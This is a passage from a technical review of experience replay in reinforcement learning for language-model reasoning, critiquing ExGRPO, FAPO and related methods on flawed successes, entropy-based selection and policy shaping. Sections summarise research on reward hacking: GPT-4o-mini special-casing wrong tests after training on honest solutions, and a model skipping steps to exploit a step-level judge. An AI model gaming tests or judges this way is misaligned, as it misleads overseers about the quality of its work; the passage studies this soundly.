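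These examples do not show a snowball effect, because the solutions in the table came from on-policy training, which had no replay. Zhan and colleagues write that they traced the code habit to high-entropy rollouts in the buffer, but the table shows only that code, entropy and the judge's verdict are correlated at each difficulty, not whether replay changed any of them.

A direct test would train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with replay and one without, and track what share of each copy's new successful solutions are flawed. It would also track the share of flawed solutions in the replay buffer. If the copy with replay produced more flawed successes than the other, and these then raised the buffer's flawed share, the test would show the full snowball effect.

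### Replaying the worst-looking successes

The closest experiment that Zhan and colleagues report changed which stored success the model replayed for each question. If high entropy marks bad reasoning and replaying bad reasoning is harmful, choosing the highest-entropy solution should do damage. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, then the average without AIME 2024:

| Stored success chosen | All six tests | Without AIME 2024 |
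|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Random | 46.3% | 50.4% |
| Highest entropy | 46.0% | 50.2% |
| No replay | 45.3% | 49.4% |

The order of the results fits the prediction, but even replaying the highest-entropy solutions, the worst choice, did slightly better than no replay. The experiment therefore shows only that these solutions were less useful than low-entropy ones, although Zhan and colleagues cite it as evidence that they harm reasoning. Choosing solutions at random was almost as bad as choosing those with the highest entropy, so most of the difference comes from the benefit of low entropy.

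The difference also varies across tests. On AIME 2024, the lowest-entropy choice scored 6.6 points higher than the highest-entropy choice, or about two problems out of 30. On Minerva and OlympiadBench, the highest-entropy choice scored slightly higher.

These scores measure only whether final answers are correct. A model could reach more correct answers through flawed reasoning and still score higher, so the results cannot rule out a snowball effect in the reasoning. They do count against the stronger claim that replaying bad solutions quickly makes the model less accurate. Zhan and colleagues themselves credit early "lucky hits" with helping a weak Llama model learn when on-policy training failed.

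Zhan and colleagues also do not report what share of the solutions in the buffer were flawed. The buffer held 202,011 rollouts at the end of their largest run. If 20 to 40 per cent were flawed, as Ding and colleagues found among right answers from other models, about 40,000 to 81,000 would be flawed solutions with right answers. The real share could differ, because it depends on the questions and the training.

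### Bad reasoning behind good results

The argument also assumes that training on a good result reinforces the bad reasoning that came before it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found evidence for this in a coding task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by adding a special case to its program, which they counted as a hack.

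They first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28 per cent of the time. They then sampled up to ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked them by hand. This left 146 examples, none containing a hack. Finally, they removed the instruction that encouraged hacking from the examples and trained the model on them.

After training, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. The final programs in the training data contained no hacks, but the reasoning in half of the examples mentioned the tests. In 32 per cent of examples it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent it identified a test as wrong. In one example, the reasoning discussed working around the wrong test before settling on the correct program.

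When Azarbal and colleagues left the original instruction in place during training, hacking fell. The harm therefore came from training the model to produce this reasoning without the instruction that had prompted it, not from the honest results themselves. Training on the same data without the instruction also raised hacking in GPT-4o. It lowered hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than training with the instruction did.

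This supports the claim that the reasoning in a successful rollout can affect later behaviour, even when the result is good. But the reasoning in this experiment was about whether to cheat, and the final programs were sound. Striking out digits or inventing program output might spread differently. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given examples, and did not involve repeated replay. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the programs alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning text.

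### Training on the model's own wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide stronger evidence that training can entrench errors. Earlier research had suggested that reinforcement learning could work almost as well with wrong answer keys as with right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in that research's training data were right. They removed these, leaving 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong keys.

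The wrong keys came from the model being trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so training rewarded it for repeating its own mistakes. Its average reward was 149 per cent higher than when it trained on correct keys, but its policy entropy was 9 per cent lower and its accuracy on mathematics tests was 8 to 10 per cent lower. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model easily earns rewards for answers it already favours and stops looking for better ones.

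The higher reward alone is weak evidence of a loop, because the keys were answers the model already tended to write and it could match them often from the start. The other results are more informative. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. On the AIME tests, its answers averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys.

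Accuracy was 1.5 per cent lower than with correct keys when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 per cent lower when all of them were wrong. When half the keys were wrong, none of five modified training methods consistently did better than basic GRPO, so better handling of the updates did not make up for the wrong rewards.

The experiment had no replay buffer, and its errors were wrong answers, which a correct answer key would have caught. Such a key would not catch a flawed success, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. Training with wrong keys also penalizes sound solutions, while ordinary training rewards sound and flawed successes equally. The accuracy losses are therefore probably a poor estimate of the harm from flawed successes.

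Zhu and Kang also did not test how hard the errors were to remove afterwards. That would require training the damaged model on correct keys and comparing it with one that had used correct keys throughout. In the toy model, flaws can persist because the factor 1 − R approaches zero as the success rate R approaches 1, and training stops changing the mix. If the model always reaches the right answer to a problem, invalid reasoning on that problem can survive indefinitely.

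### Errors in an agent's stored memories

A similar loop can arise even when the model's weights don't change. Some agents (language models that carry out tasks) save records of past tasks and use them as examples for new ones. If a bad record leads to another bad result, and the agent saves that too, errors can spread through its saved records.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents based mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to query health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. The researchers compared a fixed memory with three ways of adding new records: keeping everything, letting a language model choose which to keep, or keeping only results that matched the known answer closely enough.

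| Agent | Fixed memory | Keep everything | Model chooses | Check against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Keeping everything in memory was worse than adding nothing for the first two agents and made little difference for the third. To test whether errors in the memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same past situations as examples but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. This improved its performance, and the advantage grew over time when the original memory kept everything or kept what a model chose. This is evidence that errors build up as they re-enter the memory, which the code analysis in ExGRPO does not provide.

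But a replay buffer that checks answers resembles the last column, not the second. In that condition, the driving agent kept improving, although even its accepted paths differed somewhat from the correct ones. After about 2,000 tasks, it did better than the version with the correct paths. So small errors that pass a good check don't necessarily accumulate. Flawed successes are only loosely comparable, because a slightly inaccurate path is still a good example of driving, while a solution with invented output is a bad example of reasoning.

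An agent copies a stored record only when it retrieves that record for a similar task. Deleting the record removes its direct influence, but deleting a rollout from the replay buffer does not undo the changes that training on it has already made to the model's weights.

### Early experience and the primacy bias

Older research on replay found that training itself can also leave a model stuck, even when its stored data are good. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that relied too heavily on their early experience. In an extreme test, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then trained it on them 100,000 times. The robot failed to recover even after almost a million new steps of normal training.

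Nikishin and colleagues describe a loop much like the snowball: an agent that has learned badly collects worse data, which makes it harder to learn well. Repetition made the problem worse. In one experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. But when they gave its buffer to a new agent with fresh weights, the new agent quickly learned to perform almost optimally. The stored data were good enough, but the old agent had lost the ability to learn from them.

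To address this, they periodically reset part or all of the network while keeping the buffer. This raised one algorithm's average score on a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. Periodically emptying the buffer instead greatly hurt performance. The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that later research has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

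Giving the buffer to a fresh copy of the language model would also help test the snowball argument. If the copy learned the same bad habits, the stored solutions would be the cause. If it reasoned well, the cause would more likely be how the first model had changed during training. RLEP comes close to this test because its second run restarts from the original model, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the second model had picked up the first one's faulty reasoning.

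## Choosing which successes to replay

A flawed success in the buffer does harm only when training replays it, so a good rule for choosing among stored successes could limit the snowball effect. ExGRPO chooses by the difficulty of the question and the model's confidence in the solution. Both take little compute to measure, but neither directly checks the reasoning.

### How ExGRPO selects a solution

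The method of Zhan and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model attempts each question several times. The program stores every correct rollout and records the question's success rate.
2. It sorts the stored questions into buckets by their latest success rate, such as one in eight or four in eight. Questions with a perfect score leave the buffer.
3. It draws questions from the buckets. A bucket with success rate a has a weight of exp(−(a − 0.5)²/2), which is highest at 50 per cent. Within a bucket, every question has the same chance.
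4. For each question drawn, it calculates the trajectory entropy of every stored solution under the current model and replays the solution with the lowest.
5. Replay begins only once the model gets more than 35 per cent of a batch right.

The success rate is always current, but the solutions can be much older. For example, if the model solved a question once in eight attempts early in training and now solves it half the time, the first success is still stored with the newer ones.

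The 35 per cent threshold applies to a whole batch, so it gives little protection on hard questions. A model that solves half the questions 70 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent averages 37.5 per cent. Replay then starts, and the rare successes on the hard half enter the buffer with the rest. *DyJR* (2026), a later paper on replay, uses the same threshold when it runs ExGRPO for comparison. Zhan and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds.

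### The preliminary study

Zhan and colleagues based these rules on three models they had trained without replay, one each on easy, medium and hard questions. The model trained on medium questions averaged 42.3 per cent across six mathematics tests, compared with 41.6 for the one trained on hard questions and 41.1 for the one trained on easy questions. A model trained on all the questions averaged 45.3.

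A lead of 0.7 points is weak evidence for favouring medium questions. The model trained on them was the best of the three on only two of the six tests and tied on a third, and it trained on 12 to 15 per cent more questions per batch than the other two. The theory is more persuasive. Bay and Yearick proved that, in standard GRPO, a question changes the model most when half of its rollouts succeed.

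Zhan and colleagues justify the entropy rule by reporting that, at all three difficulty levels, the correct rollouts their judge accepted had lower entropy on average than those it rejected.

### Results

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ExGRPO averaged 48.3 per cent on the mathematics tests, compared with 45.3 for on-policy training. The table gives its gains over on-policy training, in percentage points, for every model that Zhan and colleagues tried:

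| Model | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | +4.1 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +2.7 | +29.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +7.1 |
| LUFFY, further training | +2.7 | −0.5 |
| Average | +3.5 | +7.6 |

Zhan and colleagues describe the gains of 3.5 points in mathematics and 7.6 points outside it as averages over five models, but the figures match only if the LUFFY run is counted as a sixth. The mathematics gains are consistent, but the average outside mathematics depends heavily on the base Llama model, whose on-policy version rarely gave an answer that the scoring program could read. Without that model, the average falls to 3.2 points.

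Unreadable answers may also explain part of the remaining gain. On GPQA, the on-policy versions of the two Instruct models scored 19.2 and 0.0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. ExGRPO raised these scores to 36.9 and 15.2, and these increases account for most of both models' improvement outside mathematics.

Zhan and colleagues also trained ExGRPO with the prompts, data and settings of RePO, which stores every rollout. ExGRPO averaged 41.3 per cent in mathematics, against 39.2 for the published RePO model.

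### How much the choice of question matters

Zhan and colleagues found that drawing stored questions at random lowered the mathematics average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 46.7. Choosing the solutions at random as well lowered it to 46.1, which is still above the average for on-policy training.

They also changed the curve that sets the bucket weights. The next table shows how often each curve would draw from three of the seven buckets if all seven contained questions:

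| Curve | 1 in 8 solved | 4 in 8 solved | 7 in 8 solved | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (centre 0.5, width 1) | 13.7% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 48.3 |
| Wider (width 1.5) | 14.0% | 14.5% | 14.0% | 46.2 |
| Narrower (width 0.5) | 12.1% | 16.1% | 12.1% | 46.2 |
| Favouring hard questions (centre 0.25) | 15.1% | 14.7% | 12.5% | 46.3 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a balanced focus on medium questions works best, but the default curve barely favours those questions. It gives the middle bucket 14.7 per cent of the draws, compared with 14.3 per cent if all buckets were treated equally. The rule mainly stops a large bucket from dominating, because each bucket gets about the same number of draws however many questions it holds.

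The default and wider curves are almost identical, yet their scores differ by 2.1 points. The gap probably reflects chance differences between training runs, since such a small change in sampling is unlikely to have that large an effect. The paper reports one score per setting and does not measure how much repeated runs vary. About three quarters of the gap comes from AIME 2024. Without that test, the default averages 51.7, the wider curve 51.0, random selection of both question and solution 51.0, and on-policy training 49.4. On these figures, replay accounts for more of the improvement over on-policy training than the selection rules do.

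### Low entropy and sound reasoning

Trajectory entropy is attractive because the program can calculate it from the model's own probabilities, without a judge. It only has to do this for the few dozen solutions stored for each question drawn. But the paper defines trajectory entropy in two ways.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to each token in a solution. The main text averages −p log p over the solution, but Algorithm 1, the step-by-step description of the method, averages −log p. This second average is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Taking a logarithm does not change the order, so Algorithm 1 selects the solution with the lowest perplexity. Yet Zhan and colleagues say in their appendix that they chose entropy over perplexity because entropy differed more between valid and invalid reasoning.

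The two formulas can select different solutions. Suppose each solution has two tokens, and the model has only two options at each position. In solution A, both written tokens had a probability of 0.9. In solution B, one had 0.99 and the other 0.01:

| Measure | Solution A | Solution B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, average of −p log p | 0.095 | 0.028 | B |
| Algorithm 1, average of −log p | 0.105 | 2.308 | A |
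| Standard entropy over both options | 0.325 | 0.056 | B |

Solution B contains a token to which the model assigned a very low probability, which might be a slip such as a wrong digit. The formula in the main text barely penalises this token, because multiplying by p makes its contribution small, whereas Algorithm 1 penalises it heavily. It is unclear from the paper which formula produced the results.

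Another weakness of Algorithm 1 is that it can keep replaying a flawed solution if it chooses that one first. Replaying a successful solution tends to make its tokens more likely, which lowers its score and makes it more likely to be selected the next time the program draws that question.

A more basic problem is that a model can be confidently wrong. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 is a simple pattern, and a model that has learned it may write it with high confidence. A model that has memorised the answer could also be confident when it writes the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues describe.

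The lowest-entropy solution can be flawed even when flawed solutions have higher entropy on average. Suppose a question has six sound solutions with entropies near 0.12 and four flawed ones with entropies of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.04. The flawed solutions average 0.20, but the rule selects the flawed one at 0.04 because its entropy is the lowest.

The paper's worked examples and averages show that entropy and validity are only loosely related. For the question about even and odd numbers, even the low-entropy solution contained a false statement. In two other examples, high-entropy solutions had entropies of 0.297 and 0.300, and the judge accepted the first and rejected the second. Among solutions without code, those to medium questions had lower average entropy than those to easy questions, but the judge accepted fewer of them.

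ExGRPO compares only solutions to the same question, so differences between questions matter less. The most useful evidence would be how often the lowest-entropy solution is sound when the buffer holds both sound and flawed solutions to a question. Zhan and colleagues do not report this, and their trajectory-choice ablation compares only final-answer scores. When a hard question has a single stored success, ExGRPO has no other solution to choose, even though such successes are the most likely to be flawed.

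### A detector for the first error

A process check addresses the problem directly by examining the steps of a solution. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to find the first error in solutions that reach the right answer.

The dataset contains about 85,000 solutions with correct final answers, generated by Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B checked each candidate solution three times, and a solution was kept only if all three checks gave the same verdict, including the position of any error.

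They then trained the detector by reinforcement learning. It earns 1 for correctly judging whether a solution is flawed and −1 for judging wrongly. When it correctly calls a solution flawed, it also loses |predicted step − true step|/n, where n is the number of steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the first error is in step 4. Pointing to step 4 earns 1, pointing to step 9 earns 0.5, and calling the solution sound earns −1. The distance term keeps the detector from earning the full reward by guessing "flawed" without finding the error.

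On the benchmark that Ding and colleagues used to compare judges, the detector caught 91.4 per cent of flawed solutions, and 87.5 per cent of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Both figures are slightly better than those of Qwen3-32B, the much larger model that supplied the detector's training labels.

### When the penalty takes effect

FAPO, the training method that uses this detector, gives a reward of 1 for a sound success, 0 for a flawed success and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group of eight rollouts contains S sound successes and W wrong answers, the mean reward is (S − W)/8. The advantage of a flawed success, before division by the standard deviation, is 0 minus this mean, or (W − S)/8. This is negative only when sound successes outnumber wrong answers, regardless of how many flawed successes the group contains.

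The table compares the resulting advantages with those from ordinary rewards of 1 and −1, after division by the standard deviation:

| Sound, flawed and wrong rollouts | Sound, with FAPO | Flawed, with FAPO | Flawed, ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7 | – | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 1, 2, 5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | +1.29 |
| 2, 4, 2 | +1.41 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 4, 2, 2 | +0.90 | −0.30 | +0.58 |

Ding and colleagues introduced this delay on purpose. In an earlier trial, they treated flawed successes as wrong answers from the start. The model improved more slowly at first than with ordinary rewards, but ended up better. They see flawed successes as "stepping stones" for a model that cannot yet produce sound solutions.

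The first row shows that when the only success in a group is flawed, lowering its reward from 1 to 0 does not reduce its advantage, which is still the largest possible. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. FAPO therefore gives no protection on the hard questions where a snowball is most plausible, unless the model also produces some sound successes.

With a larger penalty, the advantage of a flawed success becomes negative at a lower ratio of sound successes to wrong answers. With a penalty of 4/3, this happens once there are more than half as many sound successes as wrong answers. In tests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 when trained without a penalty, and 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 with penalties of 2/3, 1 and 4/3 respectively.

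### What FAPO achieved

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, with and without the penalty. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |
| AMC | 85.0 | 91.6 | – | – |
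| MATH | 72.8 | 74.6 | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 33.6 | – | – |

Penalising flawed successes did not lower accuracy, which rose on all six tests. Flawed reasoning became much rarer on the AIME tests but only slightly rarer on the multiple-choice GPQA.

The shares of flawed solutions are based on labels from Qwen3-32B, which also labelled the detector's training data. If Qwen3-32B misses some kinds of error, the detector has probably learned to miss them too, and the measured improvement would be too large. Human readers checked 20 right answers per test from each model and found flaws in 15 of 60 from the ordinary model and 9 of 60 from the FAPO model. This also suggests an improvement, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

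### Checking steps with a program

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided an error-prone judge by generating arithmetic word problems from diagrams that show which quantities depend on which. A program turned each of the model's solutions into a similar diagram and compared it with the original, step by step.

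In one experiment, researchers trained models with 100 million parameters on problems of 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems of 15 to 20. Some runs rewarded only the final answer, while others added a reward for the share of correct steps. A stricter version rewarded a right answer only if every step was correct. Adding the step reward raised success on a single attempt by 4 to 5 per cent on the harder problems, and the strict version also brought substantial gains.

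A solution passed these tests only if its steps and final answer were both correct. Step rewards therefore trained the models for exactly what the tests measured, and the gain does not show how many more final answers they got right. The method also needs a known solution for comparison, which most real problems lack.

### Process checks on a replay buffer

Ding and colleagues tested process checks only on fresh rollouts, as did Zhang, Neubig and Yue. *Drop the Act* (2026) did the same, using a small classifier, called a probe, to read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the base model. The probe estimates how much each reasoning step is "performative", or written for show. Rollouts with a high average score earn no reward and have an advantage of zero.

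Searches of the 2026 literature found no study that checks the solutions in a replay buffer step by step, though one may exist. The replay methods that Yoo and colleagues review choose what to replay by final answers, success rates, entropy, reward or age. Replay-GRPO, by Shu and colleagues, comes closest. It ranks stored solutions partly by whether the explanation agrees with the label, but this does not check each step.

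The extra computation is probably not the main obstacle. FAPO's detector generates about 3,000 tokens for each solution it judges, more than the 1,100 to 2,300 tokens in the solutions of the two Qwen2.5 models, but it added less than 20 per cent to training time because it ran in parallel with the rest of the system. ExGRPO uses no detector, yet its training steps took 19 per cent longer than on-policy steps on the 7-billion-parameter model, though only 2 per cent longer on the 1.5-billion one.

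Checking only replayed solutions would take even less compute. Over its 700 training steps, ExGRPO replays at most about 45,000 solutions, while the model writes about 670,000 new ones. Each stored solution also needs only one check, because the verdict stays valid as the model changes. The program has to recalculate the solution's entropy, however, each time it draws the question.

Judge error is harder to deal with. About one in eight of the detector's flags is a false alarm, and a false alarm on a hard question may remove the only sound solution in the buffer. A judge that approves nearly everything misses flawed solutions instead. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, that score adds nothing to the ranking from the answer check.

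A model can also learn to exploit the judge's scoring. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of correct steps before the first error. The model began to write down only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, which hid gaps in its reasoning, one of the faults a process check should catch. Its performance improved at first, then stalled.

Using the judge only to filter the buffer would weaken this incentive, because fresh rollouts would still earn rewards for their answers alone. Some incentive would remain, since the flawed solutions left in the buffer would be the ones the judge cannot recognise, and replaying them would make the model more likely to write similar ones.

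### Replaying the rarest outcomes

Yoo and colleagues select by advantage instead. They store individual rollouts, both right and wrong, and sample each with probability proportional to the square root of the absolute value of its advantage. Each update uses all the fresh rollouts from groups with mixed results, plus half as many stored ones, none more than ten steps old.

This rule favours whichever outcome was rare in its group. A lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. The program is about 1.6 times as likely to draw the lone success, and each replay gives it a push 2.65 times as large, so it has about 4.3 times as much influence through replay.

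The rule treats rare successes and rare failures alike, but rare successes dominate early on. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19 per cent of the questions exactly once in eight attempts, but only 0.2 per cent exactly seven times. Lone successes therefore made up 99 per cent of the highest-priority rollouts.

A lone success may be a valuable discovery or a lucky guess. If, as before, unsound reasoning succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and sound reasoning always succeeds, then unsound reasoning produces about 5 per cent of the successes on a question the model solves half the time, and about 37 per cent on one it solves one time in eight. The rule gives successes on the harder question a much higher priority, and it gives flawed and sound ones the same priority. Yoo and colleagues checked only final answers, so the number of flawed successes their method replays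 is unknown.

The method improved accuracy slightly on the three smaller models. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, advantage priority | Solved at least once, GRPO | Solved at least once, advantage priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2% | 11.8% | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9% | 16.5% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 48.9% |
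| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 30.0% | – | – |

The first three rows are averages of three training runs. On the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy with advantage priority had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the runs. The rise in problems solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts was clearer. Replaying rare successes is meant to produce such a rise, though a final-answer check also counts solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

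On the 8-billion-parameter model, a single run with smaller batches showed almost no gain. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the rare successes their rule favours make up a smaller share of a stronger model's mixed results.

A process check could be especially useful with this rule, because the solutions the rule ranks highest are among the most likely to be flawed. If 37 of 100 lone successes are flawed, a detector that catches 90 per cent of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones would leave about 4 flawed solutions and 57 sound ones. The flawed share would fall from 37 to about 6 per cent, but the filter would also discard about 6 sound solutions to problems that the model rarely solves.

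## How much to replay and how to keep variety

A method can replay too many stored solutions even if it chooses them carefully. Papers often report the share of questions that come from the buffer, which can be much larger than the replay share, the fraction of training solutions that are replayed. In ExGRPO, half of the questions come from the buffer, but the replay share is only 1 in 16 because seven of the eight rollouts for each of those questions are fresh. RLEP's replay share is almost twice as large, at 2 in 18.

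Zhan and colleagues varied the share of questions from the buffer and measured accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics tests:

| Questions from the buffer | Replay share | All six tests | Without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| 25% | 3.1% | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| 75% | 9.4% | 44.8 | 49.3 |

They conclude that too much replay stifles exploration. At 75 per cent replay the benefit disappeared, but the evidence of harm is weak, because the score was only half a point below that of on-policy training and almost level with it when AIME 2024 is left out.

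The share of replayed solutions cannot alone explain the drop, because RLEP improved on its baseline with a larger share. Raising the proportion of replayed questions in ExGRPO also leaves the model fewer chances to solve new ones. At 75 per cent, only 32 of the 128 questions in a batch come from the full training set, and the rest come from a buffer of questions the model has already solved at least once. RLEP adds replayed solutions to every question that has them, so it doesn't displace any questions. The shares of replayed solutions are also all well below 1/4, the tipping point in the toy model's example.

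### Why variety shrinks

When training makes one token more likely, the alternatives at that position become less likely. Replaying a few solutions to which the model already assigns high probability repeats this effect on the same tokens. Policy entropy falls, new rollouts resemble the old ones, and the model tries fewer approaches.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO, reduce entropy during ordinary training, so replay is not the only cause of lost variety.

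*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) uses a simulation to show how chance can lead training to favor some correct responses over others. The simulated model chose among 300 possible responses, including two sets of 20 correct ones. Both sets started with the same probability and earned the same reward, but when one happened to appear more often in a group of rollouts, it gained more probability and so appeared more often in later groups. The gap between the sets generally grew faster when the groups were smaller.

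They then ran 900 trials, some with sets of unequal size. In 832 of them, one set became so rare within 1,000 steps that it was expected to appear less than once per group. That set recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6 per cent of those trials.

Training on stored text can make a model lose variety faster. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which trains a model on its own rollouts together with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. In LUFFY's first version, entropy collapsed much faster than in on-policy training.

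They traced this to the importance weights. For convenience, they set DeepSeek-R1's probability for every token to 1, so a token's weight was its probability p under the model being trained. The size of the update for that token was then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Training therefore reinforced tokens the model was already likely to produce and had little effect on unlikely ones.

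### Policy shaping

LUFFY's remedy is policy shaping, which replaces each weight w with f(w) = w/(w + 0.1). This raises the push on the rare token from 0.01 to 0.08 and lowers that on the common one from 0.25 to 0.07.

ExGRPO applies the same formula to ordinary importance weights, which compare the current model with the older one that wrote the text. This changes the factor on each token's update from w to 0.1w/(w + 0.1)²:

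| w | Factor without shaping | Factor with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 |

Zhan and colleagues write that shaping amplifies "low-probability signals" and encourages the model to learn from the more novel parts of its experience. In ExGRPO, however, shaping amplifies tokens with a low ratio of current probability to probability when the model wrote them. A token whose probability stayed at 0.01 has a ratio of 1, as does one that stayed at 0.99. Shaping therefore favours tokens that the model has become less likely to write, whether or not they were unusual to begin with. This can preserve an old alternative, but it does not single out new ideas.

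Shaping also makes replay much weaker. If a stored solution's tokens are about as likely now as when they were generated, the solution counts only about a twelfth as much as a fresh rollout. ExGRPO's replay share of 1 in 16 then has about the same weight as a share of 1 in 180 without shaping.

The effect of shaping is clearest when all seven fresh rollouts for a question fail. The stored success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125, so without shaping the upward and downward pushes balance. Shaping shrinks the upward push to about 0.07 but leaves the downward pushes at a total of 0.875. Replay then discourages the fresh failures much more than it reinforces the stored solution. If that solution simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes, shaping greatly limits how much each replay reinforces the mistake.

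### What happened without shaping

Removing shaping lowered ExGRPO's average from 48.3 to 41.2 per cent, the largest fall in any of the paper's ablations. That left it 4.1 points below on-policy training. Without shaping, policy entropy dropped sharply early on, then rose above the on-policy level. Zhan and colleagues conclude that shaping prevents replay from crowding out exploration.

This is only weak evidence that lost exploration is more dangerous than flawed solutions, even though replaying the highest-entropy successes lowered the score by only 2.3 points. The highest-entropy run still used shaping, so it probably replayed its doubtful solutions at a small fraction of full strength. Both runs were also scored only on final answers.

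The ablation also changed how much replayed tokens count, not only variety. Without shaping, a stored token with w = 1 counts about 12 times as much as it does with shaping. ExGRPO's settings turn clipping off, and if it stayed off in this run, a token with w = 10 would count about 1,000 times as much. The drop could therefore come from lost variety, too much weight on replay, or a few extreme updates. A lasting loss of variety alone would not easily explain the late rise in entropy.

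A fairer test would remove shaping but multiply every replayed update by 0.083. That would make replay as weak as it is with shaping at w = 1, without favouring tokens that have become rarer. If the score stayed near 48.3, the benefit of shaping would come mostly from reducing the weight of replay.

Results from Li, Galhotra and Cardie suggest that leaving out shaping is not always so harmful. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with the same stored solutions, once with ordinary weights and once with LUFFY's shaping. Shaping preserved more variety in both models. The share of distinct equations across eight solutions to a problem rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on the smaller model and from 0.39 to 0.43 on the larger. Accuracy rose from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent on the smaller model but fell from 39.7 to 38.9 per cent on the larger.

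Rewarding entropy directly has not worked well either. Ma and colleagues found that adding a common entropy bonus to replay made the model's choices too random, and they suggest that the buffer already supplies enough variety. In the drift experiments of *Headroom-Drift Replay*, entropy fell faster and the score was lower with the loosest limit on replay. But the strictest limit had the highest entropy in the middle of training and the lowest score, because it allowed almost no replay and the model learned slowly.

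### Retiring solved questions

Once every rollout in a question's group is correct, ExGRPO removes the question and all its stored solutions from the buffer and adds the question to a "retired set". The question can still be drawn from the full training set, but the published algorithm never returns it to the buffer. A question can be retired before the model solves it reliably, since a model that fails it one time in ten still has a 43 per cent chance of getting all eight rollouts in a group right.

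Late in training, the retired set was about as large as the buffer, and together they covered about half of the training questions. Retiring a question stops its replay once the model has little left to learn from it.

To test whether the model was forgetting retired questions, Zhan and colleagues brought 10 per cent of them back every 25 steps. The mathematics average fell from 48.4 (the 48.3 above, rounded differently) to 45.3, and the average on the other tests fell from 58.3 to 57.1. They explain that solved questions carry little signal and take the place of more useful ones.

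That explanation is plausible, but the drop is surprisingly large. If the review affected only the steps where it took place, it changed at most 28 of the run's 700 steps. Almost half of the fall in mathematics comes from AIME 2024, and the average on the remaining tests falls from 51.7 to 49.7. The result does not support reviewing solved questions, but a single run is not enough to show that review lowers the average by three points.

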